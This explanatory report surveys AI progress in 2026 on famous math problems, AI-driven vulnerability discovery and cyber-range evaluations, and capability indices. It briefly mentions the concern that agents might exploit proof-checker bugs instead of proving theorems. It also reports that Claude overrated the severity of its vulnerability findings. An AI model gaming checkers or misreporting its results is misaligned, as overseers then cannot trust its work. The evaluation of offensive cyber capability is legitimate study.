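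On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup for Navier–Stokes without an outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed a strategy experts had expected might work. They computed an approximate solution that repeats at ever smaller scales, like the pattern in the example above, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu they also proved blowup for the unforced Euler equations. Tao describes the AI use in both proofs as heavy, and both have Lean versions.

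### Hundreds of results from single prompts

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, nearly all of them by an unreleased model working as a single agent from a single prompt. This time we also know how many problems OpenAI posed, which was about 4,000 according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

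The model made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those OpenAI posed. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of all those posed. The model solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

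The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. That is cheap for research mathematics, and the budget is too small to run thousands of agents on each problem. Most of the October results therefore came from a more capable model or from better use of a few hours of reasoning, not from expert guidance or a huge number of agents.

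The success rate still depends heavily on which problems a lab chooses. Leech and colleagues recall that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a 45% success rate. Some of the October results depend on others in the same release. One is the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have a solution in fractions. The solution uses two other new theorems that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so an error in either would undermine it.

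Mathematicians recognized some of the methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite technique of replacing a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. The model used this technique, and two papers that developed it, to solve two very different problems. Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative. One would expect a model with very broad knowledge of the literature to succeed in this way, by applying known tools to problems far from where the tools originated. That knowledge comes mostly from pretraining.

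### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the primes, which become rarer among larger numbers, but irregularly (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Riemann had connected this pattern to a function called zeta. The hypothesis is that zeta equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers with real part exactly 1/2.

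The location of the zeros limits how irregular the primes can be. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and a standard formula predicts this count closely. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in the count below any *x* is at most roughly √*x*, or 10¹² for *x* = 10²⁴. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of a weaker version, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error to roughly *x* to the power 7/8, or 10²¹. It was a major advance because mathematicians had previously been unable to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width. The proof took more than OpenAI's standard procedure of one prompt and a few hours.

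In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had already asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the full Riemann hypothesis. The model did not resolve it, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros with real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. The attempt involved about sixty agent launches, according to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs.

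Three months later, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalized version of it, written with an internal Claude model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement, in which the timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to the generalized proof on November 16. The last stage therefore took about six weeks and followed a rival's published result.

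Alpöge chose the direction. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts zeros with their multiplicity, the number of times each zero repeats. Derivatives give the multiplicity of a polynomial's zeros, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge had found that two ideas could be combined in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed replacing multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one symmetric setting to another. For a sum over the first *X* numbers, the chain would have √*X* links, or a thousand for a million numbers. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

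The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge says a written version would be about 60,000 pages long (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge expects that much of the proof is unnecessary.

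Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in only a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the steps. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two programs confirmed that its final theorem was Mathlib's statement, not an altered version that would be easier to prove. Several independently written checkers then accepted the whole proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof's 175,187 files assume only Lean's three standard axioms. It adds that the generalized version covers one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

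Independent checkers mattered more than usual because AI models had recently become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an agent do this unprompted, but had responded to the concern by writing a checker that is mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem. This checker was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

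The amount of compute used to get the result is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge, who had access to Anthropic's resources, did not disclose how much of them the work used. Without that figure, nobody outside Anthropic can compare the compute used with that of OpenAI's 10,000 agents.

### VP ≠ VNP and the December results

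On November 23 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI later released its own. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the claim that for some problems, finding a solution is much harder than checking one.

One can state it using two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are sums with one term for every way of picking one number from each row and column. For a 20-by-20 grid, each sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms.

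Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a program can turn most of the grid into zeros and compute the determinant in a few thousand steps. The permanent lacks the minus signs that make this work, and the best known exact methods need roughly twice as many steps for each added row. The new proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method that uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the grid. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

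Searching through examples could never prove such a theorem, because a proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of. Scott Aaronson noted in a November blog post that both proofs have Lean versions. Two companies with different models produced proofs at nearly the same time, which is also evidence that this level of ability does not depend on one lab's methods.

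In early December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems in which factorization can fail to be unique. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Class groups measure how far unique factorization fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. OpenAI's announcement that month concerned the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any four-dimensional shape with the same topology as a sphere is also equivalent to it in the stricter sense that calculus requires.

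| Result (2026) | Model | Agents, time and cost | Human part | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten problems, summer | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Under $2,000 in tokens per problem | People prepared the manuscripts with the model | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, September | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Disputed; earlier human work was public | Lean, but the written proof differs |
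| 372 problems, October | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mostly one agent for about three hours, perhaps $100 to $1,000 | Mostly a single prompt | Lean for 42% |
| Navier–Stokes and Euler without a force, November | Heavy AI use, model not named | Not disclosed | Buckmaster, Alpöge and, for Euler, Coiculescu led the work | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Internal Claude model | Compute not disclosed; about six weeks for the last stage | Alpöge set the direction | Lean, with several independent checkers |
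| VP ≠ VNP, November | Anthropic and OpenAI models | — | — | Lean |
| A case of Cohen–Lenstra, December | Internal version of Gemini 4 | A team of agents | The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents | Computer check of the main theorems |

### Counting the solved problems

A few famous successes could mislead if the labs publicize only what worked. One remedy is to take a list of problems compiled beforehand and count how many have since been solved. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) considers this approach for lists such as David Hilbert's and Ben Green's. It concludes that AI has probably accelerated mathematics but that the effect is hard to measure.

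Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine. Some had been solved years earlier, and somebody had merely rediscovered the solution. Even on a fixed list, the number of obscure problems newly marked as solved therefore partly measures how many people are searching the literature.

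Famous problems are less prone to this error. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

The ranking reflects what mathematicians write about, so the labs could not have arranged it to suit their models. It is not a random sample of difficulty, though, because famous problems also attract the most money and agents. Leech and colleagues used a different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), and counted apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 in OpenAI's October release alone. Language models produced that ranking by comparing pairs of problems, which makes it less trustworthy as a measure of importance. Still, the solved problems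 include many major ones by both of these very different rankings.

Counterexamples are a minority of AI results in two counts, although critics have also suggested that AI mainly finds them. A computer can sometimes search for a counterexample by trying millions of candidates, and only one needs to work. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a share of 21% in the October release. Some counterexamples also require as much theory as a proof. Blowup for Navier–Stokes is a counterexample to the idea that smooth flows stay smooth, and nobody could have found it by trying flows at random.

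Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis result also removes the doubt that AI just happened to solve famous problems that were unusually easy for it. He says that for three decades people had named this problem in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not update their forecasts regularly, so they probably expected a solution somewhat sooner than the forecasts showed.

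### Was it the model, the agents or the guidance?

Pachocki has given OpenAI's clearest explanation. He credits the base model, which has a loss of about 0.76. The October results are consistent with this, since a single agent produced most of them with a few hours of computation. But that model had also gone through RL, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates the effect of RL from that of the base model.

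For the hardest problems, a better model was apparently not enough by itself. OpenAI used thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes and went beyond its standard procedure on the zeros of zeta. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on an expert who knew where to look. Buckmaster and Alpöge guided AI models along a route that experts already favored, and obtained a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's agents had ten weeks earlier. Good human direction can evidently replace some of the extra agents.

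Extra computation also helps more in mathematics than in most fields because the proof checker Lean catches mistakes as they occur. At one error per million lines, an unchecked proof of 17 million lines would contain about 17 errors and would probably be worthless, but an agent with a checker can find and repair each one.

Two problems come close to a before-and-after comparison. Claude failed on the Riemann hypothesis in the attempt that Anthropic reported in August and succeeded in November. Anthropic had newer internal models by then, so a stronger base model may have helped, but Alpöge's guidance and OpenAI's October results were also new. According to the comment on Understanding AI, which cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, OpenAI had tried its summer model on Millennium problems without success. OpenAI solved one of them in September, but with about 10,000 agents and possibly a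 hint about the method.

OpenAI could run a much better comparison by giving its older models the same 4,000 or so open problems, with the same standard prompt and typical budget of three hours. This would show how quickly the success rate rose from one model to the next. The older models are especially useful because their training data ended before the solutions became public. To isolate the effect of pretraining, OpenAI would also have to give an older base model the same RL as the October model and compare how many of the problems each one solves.

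## What do results on finding software vulnerabilities show?

In computer security, a program can often test whether an attack worked, much as a proof checker can confirm an AI model's result in mathematics. In April 2026 the best model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in three of ten attempts. By November two models were succeeding every time against a much better defended network. These tests are good evidence of a qualitative jump in ability. The thousands of flaws that Anthropic's models have found in widely used software are weaker evidence, because such counts also depend on how much code a company scans, and because cheaper models can recognize some of the same flaws.

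### Finding a flaw, proving it and using it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner did not authorize, such as reveal private data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which means finding flaws in a program, from exploit development, which means building something that takes advantage of a known flaw. Public debate often mixes up these two skills. An exploit also proves that the flaw is real. Attacking a whole network requires both skills, along with planning, because the model has to get from one computer to the next and recover when something fails.

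Discovery is the hardest of these to score because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, and a person usually has to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability, a harmless bug or no bug at all. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code on which the best models still had room to improve.

Exploits are easier to score because a computer can check the outcome. In the benchmark CyberGym, a model receives descriptions of 1,507 old flaws and must make the affected programs crash. A crash counts only if the repaired version of the program does not crash too, which is meant to show that the model used the right flaw. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit based on how much control the model gains. In capture-the-flag tasks, testers hide text in a vulnerable system,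 and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text.

Testers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers, to measure how well a model can attack a network. They record the average number of attack steps the model completes and how often it reaches the final goal.

### The AI Security Institute's test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' security skills since 2023. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

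Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

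AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range the earlier version had failed, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges. If the two checkpoints share a base model, as versions of one model usually do, any real gain came from later training and not from a larger base model.

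AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. AISI had deliberately left a route for the model to find in The Last Ones, but it did not do so in Zero Energy. It gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems.

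AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome for three OpenAI models. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

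Twelve successes in a row are enough to rule out a mediocre success rate, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 1-in-20 chance of such a streak. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive, because AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

Longer runs do not seem to explain the progress since April. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and the model failed seven times out of ten. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run needed 73 million tokens on a network that AISI considers significantly harder. The comparison is rough because the two companies' tokens differ.

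AISI also observed a new kind of behavior in both Astra models, which formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

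Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the results do not show what the public versions will do for a user. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

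A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the company. This makes it harder to judge how well they could break in from outside. The error probably does not explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

### Small gains on short tasks, a jump on long ones

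Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short tasks. The table shows the scores from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* alongside the two models' results on Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
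| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy: the whole attack | 0% | 100% |

Errors accumulate over the steps of an attack, as they do over a long proof. This probably explains much of the contrast, although the short tasks are not the actual steps of Zero Energy. Someone who saw only the short-task results would have underestimated the gap between the two models on a complete attack.

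The scores for evading detection hardly changed, so the improvement did not extend to every skill. Nobody monitored Zero Energy, and the difference might have been smaller on a monitored network. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened too, so the two organisations evidently use the word for very different levels of protection.

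Old benchmarks now give little information about the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Public descriptions of the older flaws may have been in its training data, or the recent flaws may be harder. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 898 flaws. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of these flaws allow the result the test requires. If so, GPT-6 Astra achieved about two-thirds of what was possible.

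Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was about three months ahead. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own researchers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) call Mythos Preview's ability to exploit vulnerabilities a step-change over earlier models. They say its ability to combine flaws into complete attacks worried them most.

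### What Mythos Preview found in real software

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, not a specialized security tool. Anthropic did not release it to the public at first. It gave access to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, an effort to repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

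Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Outsiders cannot check most of these, because the industry's convention is to keep flaws secret for up to 90 days while developers repair them. Anthropic published more detail about its scan of open-source software, as of May 22:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
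|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people, out of those rated high or critical | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a few. A 90% confirmation rate is high for a task in which false alarms are a constant problem. But the rate applies only to the flaws that the model rated as serious, not to the other 16,817.

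Software maintainers are known to have patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic disclosed to them. By Anthropic's public count, which Openwall (2026) recorded, the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws by May 22 and knew of 97 patches. By November 2, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws disclosed by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

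In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) finds the low number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic says patches are few because many maintainers are volunteers with too little time, and some have asked it to slow down. It also says that it misses some patches because maintainers do not always announce them. Companies that scan their own code patch it faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

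### What maintainers made of the reports

Anthropic's public counts do not directly show how many reported flaws maintainers accepted. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a flaw counts as acknowledged once the maintainer has responded to the report, whether or not the maintainer accepted it.

In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's list of individual findings and counted 2,736 entries (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers had fixed 202 of them, Anthropic had withdrawn 245, and two were duplicates. Almost all the rest were waiting for a fix or had not yet gone to a maintainer. Garrity sees the number of withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the assessed flaws are real.

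Withdrawn and duplicate entries made up 55% of the cases with a final outcome but only 9% of the whole list. Their eventual share will probably be below 55%, because maintainers can reject a bad report faster than they can fix a real flaw, but above 9%, because they will reject some of the reports still waiting. Anthropic's records are inconsistent, since its dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when its detailed list showed only 202.

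The evidence is clearer that Claude exaggerated the severity of its findings, even when they were real. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Results varied widely between projects. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its browser Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged the false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

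The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports. One described a low-severity vulnerability, one described an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools had.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, and its developers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. If they had used earlier tools to find and fix most of the flaws that any current model can find, even a much better model would have had few left to report.

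### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, tested whether Mythos Preview was needed to find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI reports AISLE's claim that even some small open models can recognize several of them. According to VulnCheck, AISLE had also found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

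If small models could do all the work of finding these vulnerabilities, the discoveries would be poor evidence that scaling still yields large capability gains. A company could run thousands of cheap copies of a small model on different parts of a program, and the number of vulnerabilities it found would depend mostly on its budget and on the software that organized the search.

However, recognizing a flaw in code that the tester has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five of them contain a serious flaw. The table compares two models, using invented error rates.

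| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions it flags | 80% | 90% |
| Sound functions it flags by mistake | 10% | 0.1% |
| Real flaws found in the whole program | 4 | 4.5 |
| False alarms in the whole program | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Reports a person must read per real flaw | about 250 | about 3 |

On a test that used only the five flawed functions, the small model would score 80% and the large model 90%, making them look nearly equal. In a search of the whole program, the small model's users would have to read about 80 times as many reports for each real flaw as the large model's users. Pointing a model at the right file also removes the difficulty of finding flaws that arise only from how distant parts of a program interact.

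Better exploitation can reduce false alarms, because a model that can build a working demonstration can discard the suspected flaws for which the demonstration fails. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms. It concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that the newer model's advantages in discovery are more likely to be fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter most. The maintainers' severity ratings cast some doubt on whether its judgment is better. A company could also use cheap models to search for flaws and an expensive one to check what they find.

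AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes a more controlled comparison, giving open-weight and closed models the same tasks and token limits. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did worse on the range than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

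The open-weight models were therefore further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, although AISI treats the long-attack results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Many users who need only short tasks have little reason to pay more, so demand for the most capable models should depend on long tasks.

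These results do not isolate the effect of size. Open-weight models are not necessarily small, and they also differ from closed ones in their data and later training. Even a small model may owe some of its ability to larger models, since developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. If a small model finds a flaw in 2026, the task no longer requires a large model, though developers may have needed large models to get to that point.

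### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some vulnerabilities are in the mathematics of an encryption scheme, not in the code of one program. They affect every product that uses the scheme, and finding them is similar to doing research mathematics.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported such a result in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK was designed to resist future quantum computers, and nobody had deployed it yet. The attack effectively halves the strength of its keys. Breaking a scheme with 128-bit strength, for example, takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, and halving the strength to 64 bits reduces the work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

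Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack, so a lack of earlier attention cannot explain the result, as it can for some discoveries in neglected software. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage, or nearly $1,700 an hour, compared with about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. The two models' prices differ, but such a large gap suggests that many copies of Mythos Preview worked on HAWK in parallel. The result reflects heavy inference compute and a researcher's help as well as the model's ability.

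On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

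The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid after a briefing from the US government. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

As with VP ≠ VNP, success at two labs suggests that the ability does not depend on one company's methods. But the announcement gives almost no evidence about the effect of scale. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have not published the compute used, the amount of human help or the number of schemes the models failed to break. They have good reasons for secrecy, since attackers could use the details.

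### Why counts of flaws are a poor measure of capability

The number of flaws a company finds depends on how many there are in the code it scans and what share of them its model detects. A model that detects 10% of flaws will find 5,000 in code that contains 50,000, while a much better model that detects 30% will find only 1,500 in code that contains 5,000. Later searches also have fewer flaws to find, because developers repair those that earlier models found.

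Public vulnerability counts have the same problem on a larger scale, because they reflect both better models and more searching. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations reported, and found that the total exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The rise coincided with both Mythos Preview's release and a surge in spending, including up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. By October, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were patching more than a thousand vulnerabilities a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks.

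A fixed test removes most of that ambiguity, because every model is tested on the same flaws with the same budget. AISI limits each attempt at its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models from different years. Results under this limit understate what recent models can do, since those models benefit most from longer runs. Even so, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, so the tasks can no longer measure how much better a newer model is.

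AISI therefore has to keep building harder tests, and scores on a new test can't be compared directly with older models' scores on the previous one. It has published no result for Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, so the evidence of progress from April to November depends partly on AISI's judgment that the newer range is harder. The evidence of improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to the two Astra models is stronger because all three attempted the same network.

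## Do broad measures of capability show the same gains?

The gains in mathematics and computer security might be exceptional, because in both fields a program can often check whether a model succeeded. Broader measures have also risen quickly, and most of those that Epoch AI tested began to rise two to three times as fast when reasoning models appeared in 2024. But these measures, too, consist largely of tasks that a program can score. On work that people have to judge, models still fall short of skilled people, and too few tests have been repeated to show how fast they are catching up.

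### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time. At first every model fails it, then scores climb, and eventually all the best models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability.

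The method, which Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, comes from item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques for comparing people who took different tests. The calculation estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time, choosing the values that best match the actual scores. Epoch AI used this common version of the formula for a related mathematics index:

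P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty, and a sets how sharply P rises as ability passes that difficulty. The table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks with a = 0.1.

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark (b = 120) | Medium benchmark (b = 140) | Hard benchmark (b = 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
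| 140 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Ability rises by ten points from each row to the next. The last increase adds only 3 percentage points on the easy benchmark but 23 on the hard one. Because the benchmarks overlap in difficulty, the index can also compare an old model with a new one that was tested on mostly different benchmarks.

Epoch AI sets the ECI's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, a point is about 26 days of progress. The zero point is also arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small differences between models may be noise. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian version of the calculation, and according to Barry's *Updating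 the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR calculates it. METR designed 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and timed software engineers doing them. Engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

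METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is about four minutes for GPT-4.

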